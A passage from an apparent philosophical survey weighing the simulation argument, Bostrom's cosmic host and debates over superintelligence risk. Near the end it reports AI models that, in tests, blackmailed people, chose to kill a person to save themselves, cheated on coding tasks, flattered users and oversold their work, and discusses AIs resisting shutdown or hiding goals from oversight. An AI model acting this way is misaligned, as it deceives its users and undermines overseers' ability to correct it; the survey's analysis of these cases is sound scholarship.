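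The principle avoids Hartle and Srednicki's objection about the population of Jupiter, because Bostrom supposes that a certain fraction of people are simulated and asks what we should believe if so. He doesn't use our own case to work out how many simulated people exist.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson objected in 2003 that people inside and outside a simulation may not have the same evidence. On some accounts of perception, someone who sees a real hand has evidence that a person in a simulation lacks, even if everything seems the same to both. This account of evidence may be right, but it is little help to someone who can't tell which kind they have.

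A harder question is whether every observer should count equally. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) replaces the head count with a calculation from algorithmic probability, which gives more weight to things that a short program can produce. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) considers weighting each mind by the energy used to compute it. If a simulated mind used a millionth of a brain's energy, it would count for a millionth as much, though a billion simulations of each real person would still outweigh the original by 1,000 to 1. A simple head count is also a choice of weighting, though it looks less strange, and it doesn't work in an infinite universe, where the fraction of simulated people is undefined. Bostrom suggests counting people inside a sphere that grows outwards from the computer running our simulation. This is one possible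 answer to the measure problem, which cosmologists have not solved for the multiverse either.

### Does the argument undermine itself?

Bostrom bases his estimate of what computers could do on physics as we observe it. If we live in a simulation, our observations may be evidence only about the simulation, and then we seem to lose our reason for thinking that anyone could build one.

Bostrom answers that if we are not in a simulation, our physics is a fair guide to what civilisations can build, so the argument holds, and if we are in one, simulations are obviously possible. This defends the claim that one of the three possibilities is true. It gives less support to someone who has become nearly certain of the third, that we are in a simulation, because of what physics allows, since that person now has reason to doubt that our physics describes the world containing the computer. Ancestor simulations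 reduce the problem, because simulators who wanted to recreate their own past would presumably give us physical laws much like theirs.

Sean Carroll raised a related puzzle. A simulated civilisation has less computing power than the one simulating it, so a chain of simulations within simulations must end. Most simulated civilisations would be at the bottom, unable to simulate anyone. If we are typical, we are at the bottom too, which contradicts the argument's starting assumption that civilisations like ours could one day run simulations. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, replies that people at the bottom could still make simulations good enough to persuade them that conscious simulations are possible. Their belief would be true of the world above them, but only by luck.

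### Kipping's 50 percent

Elon Musk once said that the odds were billions to one against our living in "base reality", the world that no one is simulating. Kipping objects that this takes for granted that someone makes simulations. He compares two hypotheses. On the first, nobody ever simulates conscious people, whether because they can't or because they don't want to. On the second, a base civilisation does so, and there are $N$ simulated realities in all. He gives each hypothesis a prior of one half. Our existence is certain on both, so it favours neither. The probability that we live in base reality is therefore

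$$P(\text{base}) = \frac12 + \frac12\cdot\frac{1}{N+1}$$

With 1,000 simulated realities, the probability that we do not live in a simulation is 50.05 percent. The probability that we do live in one approaches 50 percent as the number of simulated realities, $N$, grows, but never reaches it. The result hardly changes when we account for the fact that we have not made any such simulations ourselves.

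The chances of about 50–50 in the headline of Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* are just the prior. If the second hypothesis starts with a probability of $q$, the probability that we live in a simulation is $qN/(N+1)$, which is close to $q$ when $N$ is large. Someone who instead gave Bostrom's three possibilities a third each would get 33 percent. Kipping's contribution is to show that a huge number of simulations does not make up for doubt about whether anyone runs them, though Bostrom had not claimed otherwise.

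The result also depends on treating our existence as equally likely on both hypotheses. Some philosophers accept a "self-indication assumption", which says that your existence favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers they imply. With 1,000 simulated realities of equal population, this assumption raises the probability that we live in a simulation from just under 50 percent to 99.8 percent. It lets people become confident that enormous populations exist without looking for them, which is a good reason to be wary of it.

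Kipping's answer would change completely if we began running simulations of conscious people, because the first hypothesis would then be false. Suppose that each civilisation that runs simulations runs 1,000, and that there are a million simulated realities in all. About 1,000 realities, including ours, would then contain simulators. Only one of them would be the base reality, so our chance of being in it would be about 0.1 percent. But we would need to know that the simulated people were conscious, and nobody has a test for that.

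### Looking for the grid

Bostrom uses this sort of evidence to answer the charge that the hypothesis is unfalsifiable. If humanity came close to posthuman technology and met no great danger, the first of his three possibilities would become less probable and the other two more so. Simulators could also tell us, for example by making a window with a message appear in front of us. These observations would bear on the hypothesis, but no ordinary observation could refute it. A perfect simulation and an unsimulated world would give the same data, so Dawid's method can't favour either. *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation* quotes the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's complaint that "the programmer did it" explains nothing. That is a fair objection to using simulators to explain the laws of nature, but Bostrom infers them from a count of observers.

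An imperfect simulation might leave traces. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) took their idea from a method physicists use to simulate the strong nuclear force. The method replaces continuous space and time with a grid of points a small fraction of a femtometre (10⁻¹⁵ metres) apart, in a region only a few femtometres across. Beane and colleagues supposed that our simulators use the same method on a much larger scale, with a cubic grid and none of the usual corrections for its coarseness.

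On a grid with spacing $b$, a particle's energy can't go much above $1/b$ in the units particle physicists use. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, arrive with energies up to about 10¹¹ GeV, so the spacing of any such grid must be no more than about 10⁻²⁷ metres. Precise measurements of the magnetism of electrons and muons also limit the spacing, but those limits are at least hundreds of times weaker.

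Physicists already expect the number of cosmic rays to fall sharply near 10¹¹ GeV, because protons above that energy lose energy in collisions with the cosmic microwave background. If the grid were causing the fall instead, the directions of the most energetic rays would show the symmetry of a cube, since particles would travel differently along the grid's axes than across them. A finer grid would leave a fainter pattern, which the collisions would hide.

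A cubic pattern would show only that space has a grid, which could exist without anyone having programmed it. Finding no pattern would be very weak evidence against simulators, because it would count only against those who use a crude grid. Beane and colleagues admit that physicists already know how to correct for most of the errors they looked for, and that all but the earliest simulators would probably do so too. Bostrom adds that a uniform grid across the observable universe would waste a huge amount of computing power. He also thinks we would be wiser not to run a test that could reveal whether we are in a simulation. The philosopher Preston Greene has argued that simulators who want to know how unsimulated civilisations develop might shut down a simulation whose inhabitants had discovered they were simulated.

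### How much energy would it take?

Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, asks whether anyone could afford to simulate us. Franco Vazza is an astrophysicist at the University of Bologna. He starts from a limit on how much information fits into a region of radius $R$ containing energy $E$:

$$I_{\max} = \frac{2\pi E R}{\hbar c \ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

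Here $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$, and $c$ is the speed of light. Erasing one bit at temperature $T$ takes at least $kT\ln 2$ of energy, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Vazza takes $T$ to be 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the microwave background. A simulator would need roughly the amounts of energy in the table just to load the data.

| What the simulators model | Bits | Energy in joules |
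|---|---|---|
| The observable universe in full detail | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 9 × 10¹⁰¹ |
| The Earth in full detail | 10⁷⁵ | 3 × 10⁵² |
| The Earth in less detail | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ | 4 × 10²⁸ |

The first figure is about 10³⁰ times the energy in the observable universe. The second is the energy released by converting a cluster of several hundred thousand stars entirely into energy, and the simulator would need about as much again at every step. The third is only the energy the Sun gives off in two minutes.

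Vazza rejects the third version because it would run too slowly. Detectors have picked up neutrinos, particles that can pass through the Earth, with energies of around 10¹⁷ electronvolts. Simulating them correctly requires a resolution of about 10⁻²³ metres throughout the planet. Light crosses that distance in about 4 × 10⁻³² seconds, so each simulated second takes more than 10³¹ steps. Vazza calculates that even a black hole, the fastest computer that known physics permits, would need geological ages to simulate one second. People in a simulation would not notice how slowly it ran, so slowness isn't strictly an objection. But if each second took a million years, a simulated century would take about 3,000 trillion years.

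Bostrom replies that critics who assume a complete simulation "miss the point". He had already said in 2003 that simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level was infeasible without new physics. He argued that simulators need only make the world convincing to the people in it. They could leave out the inside of the Earth and fill in microscopic details when someone looks. If someone noticed an inconsistency, they could edit that person's memories. Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary in the same journal and under the same title as Vazza's paper. Their own account of it, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, argues much as Bostrom does that a simulator has to reproduce experience, not physics. *Astrophysical Constraints on the Simulation Hypothesis for This Universe*, a preprint answering Vazza from a biological point of view, also proposes a simulation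 that depends on observers and computes events as they arise.

Vazza considered this in the published version of *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*. He concedes that simulating a single mind, with everything else a hallucination, faces no obvious physical limit. But he argues that when many people share a world and do experiments in it, keeping their results consistent soon requires a detailed model of the planet. Edge and Brown call this an assertion, and a rough estimate supports them. If ten billion people each took in a trillion bits a second through their senses for a century, the total would be about 3 × 10³¹ bits, less than a billion-billionth of what Vazza requires for his least detailed Earth. Nobody knows how much computing it would take to invent all those experiences so that they agree. A simulator could not fake everything with little computing.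 For example, when we run a long calculation on a computer and check the answer, the simulator has to obtain the correct answer somehow.

Vazza (2026) replied to the commentary that he stood by his result and had tested the versions of the simulation hypothesis that physics can test. That fairly describes his paper, but its subtitle makes the broader claim that it is "(nearly) impossible that we live in a simulation".

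Simulators might also live in a universe with different physics. Vazza tried random values for six physical constants, each varying over 20 orders of magnitude, and found combinations that would make it feasible to simulate his least detailed Earth. He thinks we could not test for simulators with entirely different laws. He compares us to conscious creatures in the video game *Pac-Man*, who could not work out from inside the game that our world has gravity or a third dimension. But Bostrom expected simulations because our own physics would allow enormous numbers of them. If it doesn't, then an unsimulated civilisation with our physics can't make them, and the first possibility or the second is true of such civilisations. Simulators with other laws could still exist, but the argument would no longer give any reason to think so.

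### Gödel's theorem and the Game of Life

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, claim a more general result, that no algorithm could simulate our universe, whatever energy was available to run it. They suppose that physicists have written the final theory of quantum gravity as a finite set of axioms with rules for deriving consequences. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if such a system is consistent and can express ordinary arithmetic, it cannot prove every true statement in its language. Faizal and colleagues take some of the unprovable truths to be physical facts, such as the exact internal state of a black hole. They argue that a complete account of nature would therefore need "non-algorithmic understanding", and conclude that a simulation would leave these facts out because it is an algorithm.

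Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, answers with John Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and all other cells die or stay dead. No general method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. But any laptop can run the game, because it only has to count neighbours to find the next step. Undecidability therefore limits what someone can prove about the game's future, but doesn't prevent a computer from running the game step by step.

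Redden is right. To show that no computer could run our universe, Faizal and colleagues would need a physical process that solves a problem no computer can solve, and no one has found one. They support the idea of non-algorithmic understanding with a much disputed argument by John Lucas and Roger Penrose that human mathematicians can see truths no machine could prove. Their examples from physics are also about general methods. No algorithm can decide for every possible quantum material whether it has a gap between its lowest energy and the next, but a simulator doesn't need to decide that to compute the next state of a particular lump of metal. Even if nature contained an uncomputable process, simulators in another universe might have machines that could handle it, or they could fake the finite number of results we ever check.

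David Wolpert, of the Santa Fe Institute, came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*. He assumed that a computer can calculate whatever the laws of physics produce. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene implies that a program can always use a complete description of itself. Wolpert used it to prove that a computer could simulate the universe it is in, itself included, so we could, mathematically, be in a simulation that we run ourselves. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) says that programmers inside a universe can't include their own computer if the simulation runs ahead of real time, since the machine would have to predict what it was about to do. The two claims are compatible if the simulation lags behind real time. But Wolpert's proof ignores limits on memory and energy, and shows only that computability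 is no obstacle.

| Version of the simulation hypothesis | What could count against it |
|---|---|
| Simulators with our physics compute the universe or the Earth in full | Vazza's energy limits, which rule it out |
| They compute the whole Earth only as finely as experiments have probed it | Vazza's limits on speed, if the simulation has to finish in a reasonable time |
| They use a crude cubic grid | No cubic pattern in cosmic rays with energies near the grid's limit |
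| They fill in details only where someone looks | Proof that computers can't be conscious, or that faking a consistent world costs too much |
| They have different physics | Nothing known, but our physics gives no reason to expect them |

### The cosmic host

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024, draft manuscript) extends this kind of inference to other powerful minds. Bostrom defines the cosmic host as the entity or set of entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of simulators, galactic civilisations, superintelligences or gods. He thinks such a host probably exists, because it could exist in several independent ways. We may live in a simulation. Space may be infinite and contain infinitely many advanced civilisations. There may be a multiverse or a deity, or our descendants may build a superintelligence that joins the host.

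Bostrom then suggests that the host may have norms. Advanced civilisations might converge on similar values as they learn more and gain the power to redesign themselves. If they don't, they might still cooperate, either through contact or by predicting one another's choices. He thinks we would have prudential and moral reasons to respect such norms, so any superintelligence we build should be a "good cosmic citizen". He tentatively adds that the host would probably want us to build one, and would dislike delays that make it much more likely that we never do.

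The first step is the safest because the definition requires so little. In an infinite universe, almost any set of powerful civilisations would qualify, including one whose members have never heard of each other and want incompatible things. Bostrom allows for this and describes a range of possible hosts, from completely unified to completely uncoordinated. Evidence for an infinite universe is evidence that the members exist, but it doesn't bear on whether they agree, what they want, or whether they care about what happens here.

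Bostrom's own discussion shows how uncertain the last point is. He asks whether the host would prefer us to solve the alignment problem, which is the problem of making an AI's goals match what its makers intended. Suppose most of the host's members are AIs whose makers failed to solve it. If such failures nearly always produce the same goal, the host might want us to fail too, because it would gain an ally. If they produce many competing goals, each requiring as many resources as possible, the host might want us to succeed. Nobody knows which is the case, so we can't say which outcome the host would prefer.

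He defends the exercise partly out of humility. Members of the host would know far more than we do, and it would be odd to assume that our species is better at working out what is right. He concedes that without direct communication, our own moral thinking may seem to be our only evidence about theirs. But he thinks it helps to imagine how a question would look to an observer with a different evolutionary history, just as people in a dispute can try to imagine an outsider's view. This can correct a bias without supplying facts about the observer. *What can we say about the cosmic host* asks whether the idea is mostly unfalsifiable. The assumptions it identifies as most in need of support concern what superintelligences would want, whether aliens would be rational and keen to expand, and whether very different minds would come to think alike.

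### Cooperation without contact

Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) gives a more definite account of why distant minds should matter to us. It begins with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by being selfish, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both are selfish. Douglas Hofstadter argued that if you know the other player reasons exactly as you do, you should cooperate, because they will reach the same decision. He called this superrationality.

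Oesterheld adds two premises. The first is that the universe is probably so large that it contains many agents who reason much as we do. The second is that some of these agents care about what happens in places they can't reach, as a person might be glad to know that animals in another galaxy were not suffering. We could help such agents by promoting their values here, and they could help us by promoting ours where they are.

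Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side can help by giving up one unit of what it values, and that the other side then gains three. If I help, there is an 80 percent chance that an agent like me elsewhere is helping too, and if I don't, there is a 30 percent chance. I should therefore expect to receive 3 × (0.8 − 0.3), or 1.5, more units if I help than if I don't, which is more than the unit I give up. If the percentages were 50 and 30, the difference would be only 0.6 units and I should keep my unit. Many decision theorists reject this calculation because they think a choice should depend only on what it causes, and nothing I do can affect an agent that no signal from me can reach. On their view, my helping would be evidence that the distant agent is helping too, but not a reason to help.

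To cooperate, we need some idea of what the other agents want. Oesterheld thinks we can get at least weak evidence of this. Only agents who accept this kind of reasoning and care about distant events matter, so we have fewer kinds of agents to consider. Biological and cultural evolution probably favour certain values in any social species. And we can study the values of humans who are drawn to superrational cooperation. He recommends giving some weight to the values of all such agents, encouraging moral reflection and cooperation here, and making sure our wiser descendants can take up the question. This last recommendation is also his best defence of theorising so early, since it doesn't require us to know yet what anyone else values.

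Oesterheld relies less than Bostrom on guesses about who is powerful, but his evidence about values still comes from one species. His argument also depends on the difference between the two percentages, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate that difference for agents they can never observe.

### What could change these inferences

Ordinary evidence can bear on some of the premises. The case for distant superintelligences would be weaker if astronomers found that space curves back on itself and is not very large, and stronger if they found life on Mars with a separate origin. Psychologists can measure how closely the decisions of similar people agree when they can't influence each other, which bears on Oesterheld's premise about correlation, at least among humans.

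The hardest premise to test is that advanced minds converge on shared values. If people built many superintelligences by quite different methods and they all arrived at the same values, that would be real evidence for convergence. *What can we say about the cosmic host* announces a follow-up on how leading language models assess Bostrom's proposals, but agreement among today's models would be much weaker evidence. They learned from largely the same human writing, so their agreement may show only what that writing contains. Agreement among astrobiologists about alien life has the same weakness.

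No evidence of this kind would show what any particular distant being wants. Physicists could check their reasoning about atoms by measuring Avogadro's number in several ways, but nobody has confirmed that a mind inferred by argument alone exists, so we don't know how often such arguments succeed. Contact with one alien civilisation would give us a second example of what intelligent beings value. Until then, people who try to do what a cosmic host wants are mostly acting on their own guesses. That matters little if the guesses make them more cooperative, but it matters a good deal if they rush to build a superintelligence as a result.

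## Superintelligent machines: reasoning about minds before they are built

No one has observed a superintelligence because no one has built one. Claims about it are forecasts, so people can eventually check them. If someone predicts a superintelligence by 2100, people in 2100 will know whether the prediction came true, whereas no one may ever know whether we live in a simulation. But some people forecast that such a machine would kill everyone, and it would be too late to learn that they were right after it was built, so the useful tests are those researchers can carry out beforehand.

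### Arguments made without an example

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, quotes the passage to criticise it. Good's argument assumes that someone builds the first machine, and it also needs two premises that he left unstated. The first is that better designers keep finding substantial improvements, and the second is that they don't need more and more time to find each one.

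In 2012 Nick Bostrom argued that intelligent machines would not necessarily be kind, so an intelligence explosion could be dangerous. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. Its main premise is that intelligence is skill at achieving goals, whatever they are. For instance, a programmer can change a chess program so that it plays to lose as skilfully as it used to play to win. The other premise is that no amount of knowledge about the world forces a mind to want any particular thing. Thorstad mentions the possible objection that greater intelligence might bring better moral reasoning, but this would help only if the machine cared about acting morally. The thesis is about which minds are possible and does not predict which ones engineers are likely to build.

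Bostrom also argued, as the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had in 2008, that the same intermediate aims are useful for most goals. This instrumental convergence thesis assumes that a machine has goals about the future and plans well enough to see what would help achieve them. A machine whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to cure diseases would both achieve less if someone switched them off, and both could achieve more with extra computers, so both have some reason to resist being switched off and to acquire resources. However, the drawbacks of pursuing a useful aim can outweigh its benefits, and a machine might also have a goal that takes priority over it, such as obeying its operators. Conflicting goals also don't have to end in destruction, since countries with conflicting goals can coexist.

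The appeal to the human brain is the best supported of these arguments, because it starts from something people have observed. Its premises are that the brain is a physical machine and that other physical machines could do what it does. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote in *Superintelligence* that "we are living proof that some level of intelligence is possible." He was also confident that AIs could become smarter than us, since they could have more memory and fewer of the biases that evolution left in us. He thought it far from certain that they could be wildly smarter, because many computational problems become exponentially harder as they grow, and he saw no scientific basis for predicting dates. One kind of intelligent brain is enough to show that general intelligence is possible, but it doesn't show how hard general intelligence is to build, just as one inhabited planet doesn't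 show that life is common.

### Which side has to prove its case?

People who doubt that superintelligence is coming often say that the burden of proof lies with those who expect it. In 2017 the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called this "vulgopopperianism", a misuse of Karl Popper's ideas about falsifiability. Popper had pointed out that a single black swan refutes "all swans are white", while no number of white swans proves it. A vulgopopperian uses some such asymmetry between two hypotheses to justify treating the one he prefers as true until someone conclusively refutes it.

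Häggström had in mind two colleagues in Gothenburg, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi. All three agreed that superintelligence is possible in principle. They disagreed about which of these hypotheses to believe:

- **H1:** Superintelligence is too hard for human technology to achieve by 2100, except perhaps by extreme luck.
- **H2:** Superintelligence is within reach by 2100 if technological progress continues unhampered.

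By Häggström's account, his colleagues would accept H1 until someone built a superintelligence, and they dismissed all evidence for H2 as showing a "mere logical possibility". He imagines an opponent who does the reverse, arguing that if H2 is false there must be some provable obstacle, and that we must accept H2 until someone demonstrates it. Häggström thinks both positions are equally arbitrary.

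He is right, and the comparison with swans is even weaker than he says. No search can refute "There is a black swan somewhere" because the claim has no deadline, but H2 has one. Both hypotheses are falsifiable, since a superintelligence built in 2080 without extreme luck would refute H1, and reaching 2101 without a superintelligence, after a century of unhampered progress, would refute H2.

If neither hypothesis is the default, a low probability needs reasons as much as a high one does, though the two hypotheses need not each get a probability of 50 percent. When Dubhashi compared the danger from AI to the fear that a black hole made at CERN would destroy the world, Häggström replied that physicists had published strong arguments that such a black hole was improbable, but he knew of no comparable arguments about AI.

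### Would the growth last?

Thorstad argues against an intelligence explosion. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes Good's unstated premises. His main reason is that ideas get harder to find, just as fish get harder to catch once people have taken the easy ones. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded over 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold.

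The slowest part of the work also limits progress. If machines did nine tenths of the work instantly but could not speed up the remaining tenth, the whole job would be only ten times faster. Chips are running into physical limits too, and exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings and weather prediction. Thorstad adds that rapid growth often stops. In 1960, researchers extrapolated from past growth to predict that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

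A formula from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) shows what the dispute is about:

$$\text{rate of change of intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for its quality, and recalcitrance is the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. Suppose a machine improves itself, so that the effort is proportional to its intelligence $I$, and its intelligence initially grows at 50 percent a year. Its later growth depends on how recalcitrance changes.

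| As intelligence $I$ grows, recalcitrance | Growth of intelligence | Time to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| falls in proportion to $1/I$ | Hyperbolic (infinite in a finite time) | 2 years |
| stays the same | Exponential | 14 years |
| rises in proportion to $I$ | Linear | 2,000 years |

In Bostrom's own example, recalcitrance falls and intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. He supported the example by supposing that the capacity of computer systems had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that the effort rose steeply, and that capacity is a poor measure of intelligence. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers make proportionately better systems,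 citing the difference between what Alan Turing designed and what an average person could have designed. Thorstad replies that one example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show that growth will last.

He is right that nobody has established the first row of the table, or even the second. But rising difficulty doesn't stop progress if effort rises as fast, which is how chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors for decades. Human researchers take a long time to train, whereas anyone with enough computers can copy an AI researcher at once. The outcome depends on whether effort or difficulty grows faster, and since intelligence has no agreed unit, no one can yet say which row is closest to the truth. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of a thousandfold increase within months, but a much weaker reason to doubt that machines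 could surpass us over several decades.

### Two premises and four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, published in *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne analyse an argument for danger that doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Its premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Destroy" here covers extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. Humanity survives only if at least one premise is false, and the paper describes four ways that could happen and a difficulty with each.

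| How humanity survives | The difficulty |
|---|---|
| Technical plateau: the science proves too hard | Progress has been fast, and talent and money are pouring in |
| Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research | Every country has to agree, although each would gain from advanced AI |
| Alignment: powerful AIs have goals that keep them from destroying us | Resources are scarce, and AIs may not want what we want, including our control over them |
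| Oversight: we reliably detect and disable dangerous AIs | The more powerful the AI, the more reliable the safeguards have to be |

Cappelen and colleagues say that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident in these stories to rule out a significant risk. That depends on how the four stories are related. If each had an independent 70 percent chance of coming true, the risk would be 0.3⁴, or 0.8 percent, and 70 percent confidence isn't unreasonable. But the chances may not be independent. An AI that had concealed its goals well enough to defeat efforts at alignment might well defeat oversight too. If oversight then worked only 10 percent of the time, the risk would triple to 2.4 percent. Cappelen and colleagues also consider a period of a few thousand years, which is a long time for a ban to hold.

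This approach usefully makes optimists state their assumptions, but it shifts the burden of proof less than its proponents suggest, because pessimists must also explain why all four would fail.

### Can anyone refute a story of doom?

The best-known pessimists, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that present training methods produce AIs with strange preferences that no one can predict, and that a superintelligence with such preferences would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that this argument is closer to theology than to science. They founded Mechanize, which aims to automate work with AI, and their critics say that efforts like theirs will destroy the world.

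Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that also predicts something about earlier systems, rather than for the sight of a hostile superintelligence. They call a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". Yudkowsky and Soares do cite existing systems, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks and flattered users, and the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that all this behaviour is recognisably human, so it is better evidence for human drives than for alien ones. They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendly behaviour on the grounds that companies train chatbots to seem friendly. By that reasoning, they say, a colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

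In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, an anonymous critic, S.K., replied point by point. Some models have shown an obsession with spirals that is hard to explain as human. Human drives would be little comfort anyway, since humans have committed genocide. That no AI has tried to take over means little while none could succeed. The comparison with cookies is also weak because we have long experience of colleagues and know that very few are poisoners. One reader, commenting on a repost of Barnett and colleagues' essay, argued that the relevant behaviour may not appear until AIs are very capable, so a sound logical argument should count even without examples.

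Some defenders of the pessimists point out that falsifiability is a comparison between theories. If optimists and pessimists both expect AIs to look mostly friendly until they are very powerful, friendly AIs can't refute either side. This is a good answer to anyone who infers that the pessimists are wrong because no one can test their view. It also means neither side can become more confident by watching AIs behave as both expected.

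By Bayes' theorem, if seeing a result would raise the probability of a hypothesis, not seeing it must lower that probability. Suppose pessimism starts with a 50 percent probability of being right, and misbehaviour like that on Yudkowsky and Soares's list has a 90 percent chance of appearing if pessimism is right and a 60 percent chance if it is wrong. Seeing the misbehaviour raises the probability of pessimism to 60 percent, and not seeing it would have lowered it to 20 percent. Someone who counts the list as evidence for pessimism must therefore accept that better-behaved models would have been evidence against it. Likewise, someone who says that the behaviour of today's models is no evidence about later ones can't cite it as reassuring.

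Pessimists also say that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. A weak chess player can't predict a strong program's moves but can be sure of losing. That confidence comes from many past games, though, and there is no comparable record for superintelligence. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* agrees with the complaint that pessimists can always dismiss an AI's good behaviour, by saying either that later AIs will be different or that present ones may be deceiving us. It concludes that much of the disagreement comes from different prior probabilities.

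Researchers can already test at least one part of the dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which shaped our ancestors to survive and reproduce but left us with a taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change behaviour only through genes, while gradient descent, the usual way to train an AI, directly adjusts all the numbers that determine what the AI does. This makes it more like how a person learns, so they expect AIs to mostly turn out as their trainers intend. Researchers can measure how closely trained models match those intentions, so on this point the pessimists' theory does make predictions about earlier systems.

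### What 2026 added

The rest of the hypothesis also has parts that researchers can examine separately.

| Part of the hypothesis | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| AIs can do the research that improves AI | They keep failing at research that people can do |
| This makes progress faster and faster | Progress stays steady or slows as AIs do more of the work |
| Training often fails to produce the goals people intended | Models behave as intended even in unfamiliar situations |
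| People won't notice or correct this in time | Tests reliably expose harmful goals that researchers have planted in models |

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argued that no one had observed any of the phenomena that forecasts of catastrophe require: sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that resists correction. Much of his evidence was about the speed of progress. He reported that yearly spending on AI research had grown from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on the MMLU test had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100 percent, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

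El Louadi also drew a smooth "observed loss trajectory" with no sign of acceleration. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Despite the name, he calculated the line from the growth of computing power, using a formula that links more computing power to lower loss. The line therefore could not have shown acceleration due to better methods.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, driven by "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. The research group fitted several curves to past results, including a straight line and a hyperbola, and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fit. El Louadi's claim that there is no break in the trend is out of date. But a recent acceleration can't show that faster progress will last, and the curves alone don't show how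 much of the acceleration is due to AIs doing the research.

AIs certainly do some of the work of developing other AIs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, one OpenAI model carried out the later stages of another's training from a fairly vague instruction. The article also reports that Anthropic said in June 2026 that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help, but that this might happen sooner than most institutions were ready for. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) rates all the GPT-5.6 models below the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement. *Expenditure horizon* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, cites staff estimates that AI makes researchers two to four times as productive, but warns that such self-reports are unreliable.

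It is harder to tell how good models are at inventing methods. According to METR, a few good benchmarks test whether AI agents can improve training algorithms, but most have no human baseline, or only one from people who worked for 8 or 40 hours. The problems are also often unlike those in frontier research. An agent might therefore do well on textbook problems but be unable to improve the most highly optimised algorithms. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a Princeton project called CRUX in which AI agents wrote research papers and human graders rejected them.

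On narrower problems, models have done more than make small adjustments. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible, in which two earlier models mostly shortened the training schedule while Claude Fable introduced new ideas. Poor results can also understate a model's ability. MINT reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC benchmark rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when testers let it keep its earlier reasoning, which the official set-up discarded after every action. Failing to find an ability, like failing to find aliens, is strong evidence of absence only if the search would probably have succeeded had there been something to find.

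The evidence about goals comes from tests and ordinary use. Yudkowsky and Soares cite, among other cases, a hypothetical scenario constructed by Anthropic in which several models chose to kill a person to save themselves. Barnett and colleagues answer that such harmful behaviour is rare. El Louadi argues that flattery, another of the cited behaviours, shows too much deference to people, which instrumental convergence gives little reason to expect. Ryan Greenblatt thinks that current models are misaligned. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* replies that many of the failures he describes in a post, such as agents overselling their work, look more like a lack of ability and should fade as models get better at judging what they have done.

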